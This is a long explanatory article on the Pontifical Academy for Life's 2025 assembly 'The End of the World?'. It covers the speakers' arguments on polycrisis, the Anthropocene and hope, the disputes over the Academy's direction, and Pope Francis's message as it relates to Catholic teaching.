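# The Pontifical Academy for Life's 2025 assembly, "The End of the World? Crises, Responsibilities, Hopes"

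## What was the assembly, and who took part?

The Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's advisory body on bioethics, held its 30th general assembly, "The End of the World? Crises, Responsibilities, Hopes", in Rome from 3 to 5 March 2025. The Academy's president, Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, called the title "an intentional provocation", according to Radio Veritas Asia's *International experts reflect on "The End of the World?"* (2025). The organisers were concerned about war, climate change, epidemics, energy problems, migration and new technology, which they saw as converging dangers. Pope Francis, who was in hospital with double pneumonia, sent a written message instead of making his usual appearance.

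Paglia and Francis both described the situation as a "polycrisis", meaning several crises that occur together and worsen one another. For example, a drought might drive people across a border, where their arrival strains a weak government, which then copes badly with the next epidemic. The word comes from the French thinker Edgar Morin, as Paglia told reporters (Holy See Press Office, *Press Conference to present the General Assembly*, 2025). An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future. A polycrisis can be very bad without being an existential risk, and a single event such as a large asteroid impact could end humanity with no other crisis under way. The Academy organised its meeting around the idea of polycrisis, although the question in the meeting's title fits existential risk more naturally.

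Francis used Morin's term in his *Message of the Holy Father to Participants in the General Assembly* (Holy See, 2025). A pope writes such a message for one audience and occasion, and it carries far less doctrinal weight than an encyclical, the formal letter in which he teaches the whole Church.

### The Academy and its remit

John Paul II founded the Academy on 11 February 1994 to defend and promote "the value of human life and the dignity of the person". Its first president was Jérôme Lejeune, a physician and geneticist. The Academy typically worked on abortion, reproductive medicine and the care of the dying. It studies and advises but cannot define doctrine. The pope appoints its ordinary members, the academicians, who need not be theologians. Many are doctors, biologists, lawyers or philosophers.

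In 2016, Francis issued new statutes for the Academy and, on 15 August, made Paglia its president. Until then, Gervasini writes in *Leader of Pontifical Academy for Life offers overview of academy*, anyone who wanted to work at the Academy had to sign a declaration of being pro-life. This is no longer required, but members must still accept Church teaching on human dignity. They do not have to be Catholic. Renzo Pegoraro, who was Paglia's chancellor and later succeeded him, said in May 2026 that the members included two Jews, a Muslim and two Greek Orthodox Christians.

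Under Paglia the Academy took up ecology, economics and digital technology alongside its older subjects, and he helped promote the 2020 Rome Call for AI Ethics. In November 2024 the Academy sponsored a conversation between the economist Mariana Mazzucato, one of its members, and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, who were working together on a reform of the global financial system. In a message to the event, quoted by Catholic Review (2024), Francis connected this work to bioethics by calling the search for justice and the common good an indispensable part of "any defense of every human life".

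Pegoraro calls the approach "global bioethics". He told Glatz (2025), in *The Church says no to therapeutic cruelty and yes to palliative care*, that questions about human life have to include its social and political setting, its dependence on the environment, and technologies that may help people live better or may serve to control them. On this view, a conference about the end of the world falls within the academy's normal work.

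### Dates, place and programme

The Academy's general assembly lasted from 3 to 5 March. It included an international workshop, on the afternoon of 3 March and all day on 4 March, that outsiders could join in person or online with simultaneous translation in four languages, according to UISG's *The End of the World?* (2025), an advance notice from an international union of heads of women's religious orders. The draft programme for the previous year's assembly, the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Human Meanings and Challenges* (2023), also had two open days out of three, so the academicians probably kept 5 March for their own business. Reports tend to treat the assembly and the workshop as one. Radio Veritas Asia, for example, describes the whole event as lasting two days, which is true only of the workshop.

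The assembly met at the Augustinianum, a pontifical institute for the study of the early Church Fathers, near St Peter's Square. More than 130 academicians and another 200 guests attended, according to *Only a united global family can fix crises, archbishop says* (Glatz, 2025).

Spazio Spadoni's *Pontifical Academy for Life Holds General Assembly* lists four questions that guided the meeting. Can life develop only in the forms we know? Can population growth and globalisation endanger the survival of humanity? Can scientific and technological knowledge develop without law, politics or ethics? How can the young learn to think creatively and to cultivate hope? These are broader than the usual questions about catastrophe, such as how likely a disaster is or which danger deserves attention first.

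The Pontifical Academy for Life's January 2025 programme, *The End of the World?*, set out a workshop with three sessions of talks and a closing dialogue titled "What/Who will save the world?"

| Session | Speaker | Field | Title or part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis and paradigm shifts (3 March) | Vincenzo Paglia | President of the Academy | Opening address |
| | Guido Tonelli | Physics | The vision of the world we live in |
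| | Sarah Johnson | Astrobiology | Life as we don't know it |
| | François Euvé | Theology | Co-creation and evolution of the human |
| Anthropocene and anthropocentrisms (4 March) | Jan Zalasiewicz and Julia Adeney Thomas | Geology; history | The "Anthropocene" debate and its ramifications for humanity |
| | Ian Tattersall | Palaeoanthropology | The uniqueness of the human species |
| Hopes and responsibilities for tomorrow's world (4 March) | Sheila Jasanoff | Science and technology studies | Conversations on Life: The Global Observatory for Genome Editing |
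| | Henk ten Have | Bioethics | The educational perspective |
| | Hans Kluge | Public health (World Health Organization, Europe) | The health perspective |
| Closing dialogue (4 March) | Katalin Karikó | Biochemistry | Science |
| | Paul Romer | Economics | Economics |
| | "To be defined" | | Politics |
| | Eugènia Balcells | Visual art | Arts |
| | Cardinal José Tolentino de Mendonça | Theology and poetry | Religion |

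The programme moved from the physical universe to schools and hospitals. The first session covered how science changes people's picture of the world and of life. The second covered the Anthropocene, the proposed name for a geological epoch in which human activity dominates the Earth's systems, and what sets human beings apart from other species. The programme reached practical responses only on the second morning, when each speaker had twenty or thirty minutes. Neither war nor artificial intelligence had its own talk.

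The closing session was billed as "a dialogue with Nobel Laureates". Two of the four people listed for it in the programme were laureates: Karikó, who won the 2023 prize in medicine for work behind the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19, and Romer, a co-recipient of the 2018 prize in economic sciences. Miriam Díez Bosch, a Catalan journalist and scholar of religion and media, moderated the session.

The programme was drawn up in January, so it is weak evidence of who spoke in March. Paglia, Tonelli, ten Have and Karikó were certainly there, since all four spoke at the press conference on the morning of 3 March, a few hours before the workshop opened. Karikó, who is an academician, told reporters that she would talk about the role of science in the next day's dialogue. The best evidence that Johnson, Euvé, Zalasiewicz and Thomas took part is *Vatican Meeting on "The End of the World"* (Lewis,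 2025), which summarises what they had to say. But Lewis writes partly in the future tense, so he may have worked from the abstracts, and he mistakes Thomas, a historian, for a geologist.

The evidence that Tattersall, Jasanoff, Kluge, Romer, Balcells and Tolentino took part is weaker, because their names are in the programme but not in the news reports. Glatz's list of participants' professions includes "Nobel Prize laureates" in the plural, which would fit Romer's presence. But Spazio Spadoni has the same list in the same order, and both probably took it from the Academy's publicity. Glatz, Lewis and Radio Veritas Asia don't name anyone who filled the politics seat. The Academy's YouTube videos of the main sessions would settle who took part better than any press report.

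### The Guardian of Life award

The Academy gave its 2025 "Guardian of Life" award to Sister Giustina Olha Holubets, a Ukrainian nun and clinical psychologist at a medical genetics centre in Lviv. She heads Perinatal Hospice – Imprint of Life, which supports parents who continue a pregnancy after doctors have found a condition that the child is unlikely to survive. She told the press conference that the work began in 2013, has been carried out in Lviv since 2017, and was the first perinatal palliative care in Ukraine. Her colleagues offer medical, psychological and spiritual help through the pregnancy, birth and the baby's death. They also help with the funeral and hold meetings for bereaved families. She said that couples in this situation often get no support from relatives or even medical staff.

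The January programme lists the ceremony at 6 p.m. on 4 March, just before Paglia's concluding remarks. But a Catholic News Service photograph with Glatz's report shows Paglia presenting the award at the press conference on 3 March, and Radio Veritas Asia's report on the opening quotes Holubets's words on receiving it. The earlier date is better supported. Paglia may have honoured her again before the full audience on 4 March, but no report describes it.

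### The dispute over the Academy's direction

Holubets's work was the only item on the programme close to what John Paul II founded the Academy to do. No talk title mentions abortion, euthanasia or the embryo, and genome editing is the closest topic. Critics of the Academy had complained about this kind of change for years, although the complaints that follow are about the institution in general, not the March 2025 assembly.

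One complaint is about the Academy's subject matter. The Center for Family & Human Rights (C-Fam), an American pro-life group, reported the new course in an article titled *Vatican Academy "Rethinks" Pro-Life, Will Focus on Social Justice*, with sceptical quotation marks around "Rethinks". The same article includes a good reply from an unexpected source, Cardinal Elio Sgreccia, who had led the Academy before Paglia's time. He indicated that many of the supposedly new topics, including social justice and environmental ethics, had always been within its scope, and he pointed to an encyclopedia of bioethics that he had co-edited.

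Other critics object to the people involved. In February 2026, The Catholic Herald's *Vatican academy member who backed abortion speaks at Rome plenary* (2026) reported on Mazzucato, who joined the Academy in October 2022 and had earlier expressed support for abortion rights. For readers who believe the Academy exists to oppose abortion, her membership is harder to accept than a lecture on geology.

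The deepest disagreement is about moral reasoning. In June 2026 Paglia, by then retired, told an Italian Catholic news site that he had wanted to rethink the idea of "nature" behind a "static and immutable vision of natural law". In Catholic thought, natural law is the set of moral principles that reason can find in human nature. Bishop Robert Barron of Minnesota answered that a coherent morality needs absolute norms, and that Paglia and his colleagues had been trying to get rid of them. Catholic Culture's *Archbishop Paglia criticizes pontifical academy, JPII Institute before his leadership* reports the exchange, which concerned sexual and family ethics. A conference on planetary crises doesn't depend on settling that dispute.

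Paglia defends the wider remit by arguing that threats to life have become global. "From the climate crisis to nuclear weapons, the human being can destroy itself," he said at the press conference of 3 March, as Radio Veritas Asia reported. According to Glatz, he added that the Academy draws on many disciplines because people will be saved by acting together, not by any one person. Leonardo Pucheta, a lawyer, defends Francis on similar lines, though as a member of the Academy he is not a neutral judge. In *Academia y Ciencia al servicio de la Humanidad* (2025), he reads the pope's bioethics as continuous with earlier teaching, citing Francis's repeated condemnations of abortion, euthanasia and surrogacy, and attributes the differences to emphasis and ways of communicating. If Sgreccia was right about the original scope, the complaint about subject matter concerns how much time the Academy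 gives each topic, and the critics are correct that this balance has shifted. Paglia's argument does not address the objection about moral norms.

### After the assembly

Paglia's presidency ended within three months of the assembly. He turned 80 on 21 April 2025, the day Francis died, and the new pope, Leo XIV, chose Pegoraro to replace Paglia. Gervasini dates the appointment to 27 May, while Otamendi (2026), in *Papal boost to the Pontifical Academy for Life*, says Pegoraro has held office since the 28th. The choice favoured continuity, as Pegoraro, a priest and bioethicist with a medical degree, had been chancellor since 2011. He told Glatz that he had been advised to continue the dialogue among disciplines, including on the environment and fair access to health care, without forgetting the beginning and end of life. The statutes that Leo signed on 27 February 2026 created a new class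 of "supporters" to assist the Academy's work, but Aleteia (2026) considers the changes minor compared with those of 2016.

The next general assembly, on health care, met at the Augustinianum on 16 and 17 February 2026. Pegoraro had planned it around the sustainability of health systems, with examples from five continents, and wanted it to cover countries where people die for lack of food, clean water and basic medicine. Mazzucato spoke there on the economics of health care for all.

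## What did the speakers say about the threats and the possible responses?

Paglia, Tonelli, ten Have and Karikó have the fullest record because the Holy See Press Office published their press-conference texts. Lewis gives only a sentence or two each to the talks by Johnson, by Euvé, and by Zalasiewicz and Thomas. The press reports give only the titles for Tattersall, Jasanoff, Kluge and the closing dialogue, though Spazio Spadoni links to abstracts that the Academy published.

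### Paglia's reading of the Flood

Paglia used the story of Noah in Genesis 6–9 to describe the crisis. In the story, human beings have filled the earth with violence, and God decides to wipe them out. He warns one righteous man, Noah, who builds an ark for his family and for animals of every kind. The Academy put an image of the ark from St Mark's in Venice on its programme.

As Paglia read the story, evil grew until it crossed a threshold, and the world could no longer hold it and it spilled over everything. He asked his listeners to think of the new threshold of destructive power that humanity has reached. The official English translation has a "quantitative increase" in evil, but the Italian original, in the Holy See Press Office's *Conferenza stampa di presentazione dell’Assemblea Generale della Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2025), has *salto qualitativo*, a qualitative leap. The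 Italian fits the argument better, because crossing a threshold changes the kind of harm as well as the amount. For example, a town can rebuild after occasional bad storms, but if storms come faster than it can rebuild, people leave for good.

His response was "a common ark for everyone" (in Italian, an ark *con tutti dentro*, "with everyone inside"). It would protect what he called the logic of creation while the waters covered everything else. He admitted that life in the ark is not easy, because harmonising the differences between the people in it takes a lot of effort.

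Paglia also drew an account of hope from the end of Noah's story. Noah waits forty days, then spends several weeks sending out birds to look for dry land. Paglia called this "industrious and explorative waiting" and contrasted it with resignation. Noah trusts a promise, but he also gathers evidence and has to decide when to act on it.

According to Lewis, Paglia said that the end of the world would this time come not from "a raging God" but from "the vast and unrelenting corruption perpetrated by man". He was more specific at the press conference, where, Glatz reported, he said that a few people cannot manage the common good and that at present those few may be "the richest and the most powerful". He described people who believe they are "the eternal fathers and no longer fragile". "Eternal fathers" probably translates the Italian *padreterni*, a mocking word for people who think they are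 God Almighty. He said the poor, by contrast, have a light that can counter the power of the few.

These two diagnoses call for different remedies. If corruption runs through all of humanity, people in general need a change of heart, but if a small group makes the decisions, the remedy is to take some of that power away from them by political means. The Flood story fits the first diagnosis much better, since everyone outside the ark drowns, however guilty they are.

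### Does the story suit dangers that people could prevent?

In one respect, the Flood is more like modern dangers than Paglia's line about the "raging God" suggests, because human wrongdoing brings on the disaster in Genesis too. The Hebrew uses the same verb for how people have ruined the earth and for what God is about to do to it (6:12–13), so the destruction completes what people began. Genesis describes God's feeling as grief (6:6).

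The story of Noah is a poor fit for prevention. Noah can't stop the rain, and God doesn't ask him to try. He gets a warning that cannot be wrong, and he builds a shelter. A government worried about an epidemic or a drought gets uncertain warnings, often years ahead, and can still make the disaster less likely. The ark is a better image for measures that protect against a disaster, such as sea walls, seed banks and stocks of medicine, than for efforts to prevent one, such as cutting emissions or negotiating a peace.

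The ark in Genesis saves only eight people, but Paglia's has "everyone inside". He had good reason to make this change, because an ark for a chosen few would resemble a bunker for the rich people he was criticising. He told reporters that the Academy wanted a future of hope for all "without leaving anyone behind", according to Catholic World Report's *Pope Francis warns of ‘planetary crisis’* (2025). But an ark for everyone would also carry the people whose corruption caused the flood. Paglia partly acknowledged this when he remarked on the difficulty of life in the ark, though he didn't say how the passengers would restrain one another. The problem remains in Genesis too, where God observes after the flood that the human heart is still inclined to evil (8:21).

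The book of Jonah might have served Paglia better. Jonah announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days, the king and people repent, and the city survives. His warning succeeds because people act on it and so make it false, which is what climate scientists and epidemiologists hope for.

Some Catholics reject the premise. In the comments under the Catholic World Report story, one reader wrote that God, not man, will bring about the End, and guessed that people have given the same warning in every crisis in history. Another complained that the theme left out the spiritual crisis of lost faith. The first objection depends on what "the end" means, since someone can believe that only God will end history and still think that humans could kill most people now alive.

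### Tonelli on fragility

Tonelli, a particle physicist at the University of Pisa, gave an account of physics that counters any belief among the powerful that they are no longer fragile. He argued that a change in scientific theory produces an even more radical change in culture, because people come to organise themselves and relate to one another differently. For thousands of years, he said, human beings saw themselves as the one fragile thing in an eternal natural world, and they worshipped the Sun, the Moon and the planets because these seemed immortal. Art, philosophy, science and religion all came out of this painful comparison, as did the wish to leave something permanent behind. Achilles, for example, chose a short life that poets would sing about, and the pharaohs built tombs to rival mountains.

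Modern science has removed the contrast. Tonelli said that every material structure is fragile, even the most imposing, and called this "a sort of original sin" of matter. He asked whether the new picture would strengthen solidarity among people or make them more aggressive and selfish, and left that question for the Church to think about.

He was right to leave it open. People who learn that their food supply is precarious may share what they have or hoard it, and physics doesn't determine which. The Sun has about five billion years left, while a harvest can fail this summer, so knowing that all matter is fragile doesn't help us decide which danger to deal with first.

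His history is probably too simple as well. The Flood is an ancient story in which the natural world breaks down, and ten Have told the same press conference that ideas of decline and collapse have circulated in every civilisation.

This view also conflicts with Paglia's, though neither man pointed it out. In Catholic teaching, original sin is a condition humans inherit from a human fault, and stars and mountains have committed no fault. If fragility is simply a law of matter, nobody is to blame for it, but Paglia's whole argument is that somebody is.

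### Ten Have's three responses

Henk ten Have, a Dutch bioethicist at Anáhuac University Mexico who previously worked at UNESCO, focused on how talk of catastrophe affects people. He argued that climate change, war, political polarisation and failing democracies encourage apocalyptic views, that these views make it hard to imagine any future at all, and that the young suffer most from this. Radio Veritas Asia quotes him as saying "young people are pessimistic about the future", although he cited no survey in his published text.

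He didn't think that more education would cure fatalism by itself, since a teacher can pass on despair as easily as anything else. It depends on what schools teach. He wanted pupils to study the past, where they would find many earlier predictions of collapse, and the present, where apocalyptic ideas vary with people's wealth, culture and religion. Then he wanted them to learn that there are at least three ways to respond:

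- **Resignation** means giving up the idea that anyone can avert decline.
- **Resistance** means trying to eliminate "degeneration" and bring about renewal through science, or through social and genetic engineering.
- **Re-evaluation** means reappraising fundamental values and raising them, and then changing things persistently and piece by piece.

Ten Have favoured re-evaluation because it rests on the hope that things can change for the better. He told reporters that schools should stimulate the imagination so that people can "think about possibilities that are not yet there".

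Other accounts make resistance sound more attractive than he did. Anáhuac University Mexico's *The School of Bioethics, present at the 30th General Assembly* (2025) describes it as a search for solutions through science and social action, and according to Lewis, he recommended resistance and re-evaluation together. His own text uses the words "degeneration" and "genetic engineering", which recall the eugenics of the early twentieth century, when reformers hoped to save society by controlling who had children. That would explain why he didn't choose resistance.

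But ten Have's definition of resistance is too broad, because it includes vaccines, which are also an effort to avert disaster through science. Karikó, whose research made the mRNA vaccines possible, was speaking at the same press conference. Slow reform of values would not have produced a vaccine in 2020. Ten Have also said that avoiding extinction would take "all types of wisdom", so the most charitable reading is that he objects to technology when people use it to avoid asking what they value.

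### Was bioethics a response to possible extinction?

Ten Have claimed that the hope behind re-evaluation was the basic motivation for launching bioethics in the 1970s, and he connected this to avoiding the possible extinction of humankind. This fairly describes the motivation of Van Rensselaer Potter, the American cancer researcher who brought the word "bioethics" into use. Potter published an article called "Bioethics, the Science of Survival" in 1970 and the book *Bioethics: Bridge to the Future* in 1971. He thought scientific knowledge was growing faster than the wisdom to use it, and he wanted a new discipline that would join biology to human values so that the species could survive.

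Ten Have's description is right about Potter, who popularised the word "bioethics", but much less accurate about the discipline that followed. In 1971 the physician André Hellegers founded a centre at Georgetown University in Washington that used the same word for the ethics of medicine and biological research. Most bioethicists followed Hellegers and worked on experiments with patients, reproduction, transplants and the end of life. Potter was unhappy with this narrowing, and in 1988 he published *Global Bioethics* to bring medical and ecological questions back together.

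This history is relevant to the dispute over the Academy's direction. John Paul II's Academy usually worked on subjects close to Georgetown's, while a conference on planetary crises is much closer to Potter's. Ten Have has sided with Potter for years, in books such as *Global Bioethics* (2016) and *Wounded Planet* (2019). Anáhuac University Mexico says that in Rome he again presented bioethics as a critical discourse about unjust structures as well as individual dilemmas.

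He returned to the theme a year later, when about 200 people met at the Alfonsian Academy in Rome to discuss whether bioethics was slowly dying out. cssr.news' *Bioethics in a time of trial and transformation* (2026) reports that he answered, "Bioethics will not end, but be transformed". He said this would take broader horizons and more attention to history, similar to what he had asked of schools.

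### Zalasiewicz and Thomas on the Anthropocene

Zalasiewicz, a British geologist, and Thomas, a historian at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana, spoke about the debate over the Anthropocene. According to Lewis, they warned that industrialisation and globalised consumption have destabilised the planet, and that people therefore have to reconsider their responsibility for it.

Zalasiewicz came to Rome as a party to the debate over whether to make the Anthropocene an official epoch, a formal division of the geological time scale. The present epoch, the Holocene, began about 11,700 years ago. The Anthropocene Working Group, which Zalasiewicz chaired for its first decade, had spent some 15 years on a proposal for a new epoch starting in the 1950s. In March 2024, a year before the assembly, the Subcommission on Quaternary Stratigraphy, which is responsible for the most recent part of the time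 scale, voted it down. Zalasiewicz disputed the way the vote was run, but the International Union of Geological Sciences upheld the result.

The vote concerned classification, so it does little to weaken the warning that Lewis reports. A geologist could vote no and still accept that human beings have changed the climate, the oceans and the soil.

The choice of date affects who bears responsibility. Starting the epoch in the 1950s ties it to the economic boom after the Second World War, and so to the countries and companies that drove it. Many opponents replied that humans had been transforming the planet since they began to farm. The Breakthrough Institute's *Moving On from the Anthropocene* argues for treating the Anthropocene as a geological "event", a looser term for a change that can start at different times in different places. This fits the evidence of early farming and forest clearance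 better, but it spreads the blame across the whole species and many thousands of years. Paglia's two diagnoses differ in much the same way, since one blames a corrupt humanity and the other blames the powerful few.

Catholic institutions kept using the word "Anthropocene" after the vote. In September 2024 the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, a separate Vatican body, held a conference on "Sciences for a Sustainable Anthropocene", according to the University of Notre Dame's *Keeley Vatican Symposium* (2025). Some participants then attended an April 2025 event at Notre Dame that Thomas helped to lead. The event plan in the University of Notre Dame's *The Catholic Church and the Anthropocene* (2025) calls the Anthropocene a "new planetary state", a description that doesn't depend on geologists' approval.

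### Euvé, Johnson and Tattersall on life and the human

François Euvé, a French Jesuit theologian, argued that evolution and ecology should change how Christians think about creation. He proposed what he calls co-creation, in which God acts through natural processes that are still going on, and human beings take part in them rather than just looking after a world God finished long ago. This conflicts somewhat with Paglia's ark, which guards an order that already exists. Someone who believes in a finished creation will be wary of changing it, while a co-creator has more freedom to change it and more responsibility for the results. The two views can be partly reconciled, since Paglia called the return to dry land "a kind of new creation". Lewis's short summary doesn't show where Euvé would set limits, for example on editing human genes.

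Sarah Johnson, an American planetary scientist, spoke about the search for life beyond Earth and the biological assumptions that can mislead scientists. Outside the assembly, she has researched "agnostic" signs of life, which don't depend on DNA or any other chemistry found on Earth. One such sign would be a molecule too complex to form easily without living things. Her subject has little to do with how to respond to a crisis, but it helps separate the end of humanity from the end of life, which the assembly's title runs together. Life on Earth would continue without humans, and any life elsewhere might not be affected at all.

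Ian Tattersall's talk was titled "The uniqueness of the human species". In his books, Tattersall, a palaeoanthropologist at the American Museum of Natural History, argues that humans came to think in symbols late and rather suddenly. If he repeated this in Rome, it would have suited the session, because people need symbols to describe a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet.

### Jasanoff and Kluge on genome editing and health

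The programme listed Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and society, to speak about the Global Observatory for Genome Editing, which she helps to lead. The John Templeton Foundation's *Toward a cosmopolitan ethics for biotechnology and the human future* describes the project's aim as bringing the meanings that different societies attach to human life into the debate. The worry is that experts discuss technique, such as whether an edit is safe, and never ask what people want human life to be.

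Eleven weeks after the assembly, Jasanoff and the other organisers of the Observatory's international summit argued in *A Reset for Bioethics* (2025) that societies should stop putting science and technology first when deciding how to govern changes to human life, especially changes that children would inherit. They also want to re-examine who benefits from research, who bears its risks, and where it should stop. Their proposals are close to ten Have's re-evaluation, but they concern genetic engineering, which he had placed under resistance.

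Hans Kluge, the World Health Organization's director for Europe, was the speaker on health. His record elsewhere suggests an interest in institutions. The Council of Europe's *Mr Hans Henri P. Kluge* (2025) credits him with starting a commission on health and sustainable development, whose work led to a G20 task force on paying for health and a European network for disease control. These are practical ways to deal with a polycrisis, and the other speakers' recorded arguments include few such measures.

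### Karikó and the question of who will save the world

The closing dialogue asked "What/Who will save the world?", but the published reports don't record the answers. Karikó's remarks at the press conference are the best indication of hers. She said science is fun and resembles detective work that ends with a solution instead of a culprit. She stressed that physicians and basic scientists think differently and can invent something new if they respect each other. She wouldn't take personal credit for the vaccines. RNA had been discovered 64 years earlier, by her count, and hundreds or thousands of scientists had added to the knowledge since. She had learned from articles by people who are no longer alive, and had not expected her own work to become so important.

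Paglia had also said that people would be saved together, but he meant all of humanity, with the poor at its centre, while Karikó meant researchers. Researchers can settle many of their disagreements by running an experiment, but no experiment can determine how humanity should share the burdens of a warmer climate. Similarly, scientists can't decide which country gets a vaccine first, even though they can establish that it works.

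Karikó made one definite request of governments, for affordable, high-quality childcare. She said many women train as scientists and then give up research when they have children because they can't afford help, and she wanted more of them to be able to stay and make discoveries. It was the most specific public policy that anyone proposed in the press-conference texts.

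## What did Pope Francis tell the assembly, and how does it fit Catholic teaching on catastrophe and hope?

Francis dated his message 26 February 2025 and signed it in Rome's Gemelli hospital, where he had been a patient since 14 February. The academicians heard it at the Augustinianum on 3 March. A reporter asked Paglia whether the pope's complaint about national self-interest was related to the public quarrel between the governments of the United States and Ukraine. Paglia replied that the text predated the hospital stay, according to Aleteia's *Pope worried about politics focused on interests of the few* (2025). Pucheta writes that Francis composed it in hospital. Both may be partly right, if Francis had a draft before he fell ill and approved the final version in hospital. On either account he wasn't responding to the quarrel, which broke out in the Oval Office on 28 February, two days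 after the date on the message.

The message is only about a page and a half long. Francis cited earlier documents at nearly every step, so much of his argument is in those texts.

### Six crises and a wasted pandemic

Francis wrote that the convergence of wars, climate change, energy problems, epidemics, migration and technological innovation makes people ask about the destiny of the world, though he didn't rank these issues or explain how they affect one another. He focused more on why people fail to respond, which he attributed to "our profound resistance to change". As an example, he wrote that humanity had "squandered" the Covid pandemic, when it could have done more to transform consciences and social practices.

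He took that verdict from paragraph 36 of *Laudate Deum* (Holy See, 2023), his exhortation on the climate crisis. There he applied it to the financial crisis of 2007–8 too, and blamed the policies that followed both crises for giving more freedom to the powerful, "who always find a way to escape unscathed". He had first written those words in *Fratelli tutti* (2020), his encyclical on social friendship, about the financial crisis alone. The message to the Academy leaves out the powerful and mentions only consciences and practices, so it reads more like a call to personal conversion than its source does. In *Laudate Deum*, Francis thought that the most effective solutions would come from major political decisions, and that no change would last unless people's convictions and ways of living changed.

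"Squandered" is a little harsh, since researchers produced vaccines within a year and the World Health Organization's member states adopted an agreement in May 2025 on preparing for the next pandemic. But Francis was talking about habits and social arrangements, where his criticism was fairer.

### Science, creation and Teilhard de Chardin

Francis asked the academicians to re-examine their picture of the cosmos and to listen to the sciences. He linked this listening to the Synod, a worldwide consultation of Catholics that ended in 2024, and noted that some academicians belonged to study groups that grew out of it. Through such encounters, he wrote, "we realize that our parameters regarding anthropology and culture require profound revision". "Anthropology" here means an account of what a human being is. Critics who think the Academy wants to loosen moral norms could find support in his call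 for revision, though Francis named no norm to revise and drew his examples from the structure of matter and the evolution of living things.

He added that these sciences show nature to be more dynamic than people imagined in Newton's time, and that theologians therefore need to rework the idea of "continuous creation", the doctrine that God started the world and keeps it in existence at every moment. Euvé's talk on co-creation attempted something similar.

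Francis's model for this kind of work was Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a French Jesuit and palaeontologist. According to Centore in *Panel discussion on Laudato Si’ and Teilhard de Chardin*, Teilhard held that spirit pervades all matter and that creation is still evolving. He believed that this evolution was converging on Christ. Francis called Teilhard's attempt to talk with the sciences "partial and unfinished, but daring and inspiring". He also quoted Teilhard wondering whether someone must throw a stone into the pond, and end up "killed", to open the way. The remark fits Teilhard's life, since his superiors kept him from publishing his main religious works, which appeared only after his death.

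Teilhard was an awkward choice of model because in 1962 the Holy Office, then the Vatican department responsible for doctrine, warned that his works were full of ambiguities and even serious errors that offended Catholic doctrine. It asked bishops and heads of seminaries to protect minds, especially those of the young, from the danger. In 1981 the Vatican confirmed that the warning still stood.

Francis's defenders can point out that the Holy Office issued a warning, not a ban, and expressly did not judge Teilhard's science. Francis praised Teilhard's method of taking scientists seriously but did not endorse the system Teilhard built with it. His cautious predecessor, Benedict XVI, also spoke warmly in 2009 of Teilhard's "great vision" of a cosmos that becomes an offering to God. These are good replies to the charge that Francis was promoting error. But readers can't tell from his phrase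 "partial and unfinished" which parts of the work to avoid, and a sentence on the 1962 warning would have helped.

### Hope as a common effort

According to Francis, the new ways of understanding the world's evolution can provide "signs of hope". He cited paragraph 7 of *Spes non confundit* (2024), the document in which he proclaimed 2025 a Jubilee, a holy year of pilgrimage and forgiveness. There he had urged Catholics to recognise the good in the world, so that evil and violence would not seem overwhelming. The signs in that document are mostly things that people want or do, such as longing for peace, having children, and looking after prisoners, migrants and the sick. For the Academy he added a more abstract sign, the connectedness of all living things.

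The weakest step in the message is treating connection as grounds for hope. Connection spreads harm, such as viruses and banking panics, as easily as help, and a polycrisis is itself a case of things being too closely connected. Connection gives grounds for hope only if people use it well, so the argument depends heavily on Francis's next point, that hope is something people do. He contrasted "waiting with resignation" with "striving with zeal towards true life", much as Paglia and ten Have did on the first day. He was blunter in *Laudate Deum*, written before the 2023 climate talks in Dubai, where he said that to say there was nothing to hope for "would be suicidal", because it would expose everyone, especially the poorest, to the worst effects of climate change.

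Francis also said that people have to hope together, quoting *Spe salvi* (Benedict XVI, 2007). Benedict was answering the charge that Christian hope is selfish, a way of saving one's own soul while abandoning the world to its misery. He drew on the French Jesuit Henri de Lubac, who had shown that the early Church thought of salvation as communal. As Francis quotes him, hope "is linked to a lived union with a 'people'". But the subject of Benedict's sentence is "this real life", meaning everlasting life with God, and his "people" are those whose God is the Lord. Francis applied the words to hope in general, and in his next paragraph drew a conclusion about international bodies.

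Benedict partly supports Francis, adding that this vision of a shared blessed life "also has to do with the building up of this world". But he also set a limit that Francis's message lacks. He argued that goodness doesn't accumulate the way knowledge of nature does, because each generation is free to reject what earlier ones learned. In his view, good institutions are necessary but can't guarantee a good world, and anyone who promises a better world that will last for ever "is making a false promise".

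Francis closed by entrusting the academicians to Mary, with a line about the "people of life" on their way to "a new heaven and a new earth". The line comes from the final paragraph of John Paul II's *Evangelium vitae*, the 1995 encyclical on abortion, euthanasia and other threats to life. In the encyclical, it comes just before a prayer for babies "not allowed to be born", the poor, victims of violence, and old and sick people killed out of indifference or "misguided mercy". Francis mentioned neither abortion nor euthanasia, but the prayer that follows the line in the encyclical covers both. It also covers poverty and violence, which fits Cardinal Sgreccia's claim that social justice was always within the Academy's scope.

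### Two meanings of "the end of the world"

The "end" of the world can mean its goal or the point at which it stops. Revelation 21:1 describes the goal as "a new heaven and a new earth". According to the Holy See's *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, the official summary of Catholic belief, God will renew the universe together with the human race at the end of time. Eschatology, the Christian teaching on these last things, therefore treats the end of the world as something to look forward to. The Second Vatican Council (1962–1965), a meeting of the world's bishops, taught in *Gaudium et spes* 39 that nobody knows when or how this will happen. A nuclear war or a runaway epidemic would be an end in the other sense, and God has not promised that renewal would follow it.

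People who confuse the two can go wrong in opposite ways. If they see a war as the start of the end that God brings about, resisting it looks pointless or even disobedient. Moreau (2021), in *Commentaire du Catéchisme de l’Église Catholique*, warns that the Bible's apocalyptic passages are hard to interpret and that it would be dangerous to take them literally and apply them to the present. Others make the opposite mistake of treating a safer world as the kingdom of God, and so expect more from politics than it can deliver.

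The Council also taught in *Gaudium et spes* (Holy See, 1965) that Christians are mistaken if they think seeking a city to come lets them shirk their earthly responsibilities, because their faith binds them to these duties all the more. In a passage that the USCCB's *Catechism of the Catholic Church* reproduces, the bishops wrote that the expectation of a new earth "should spur us on" to care for this one. They added that people will find the good fruits of their work again, purified, in the world to come.

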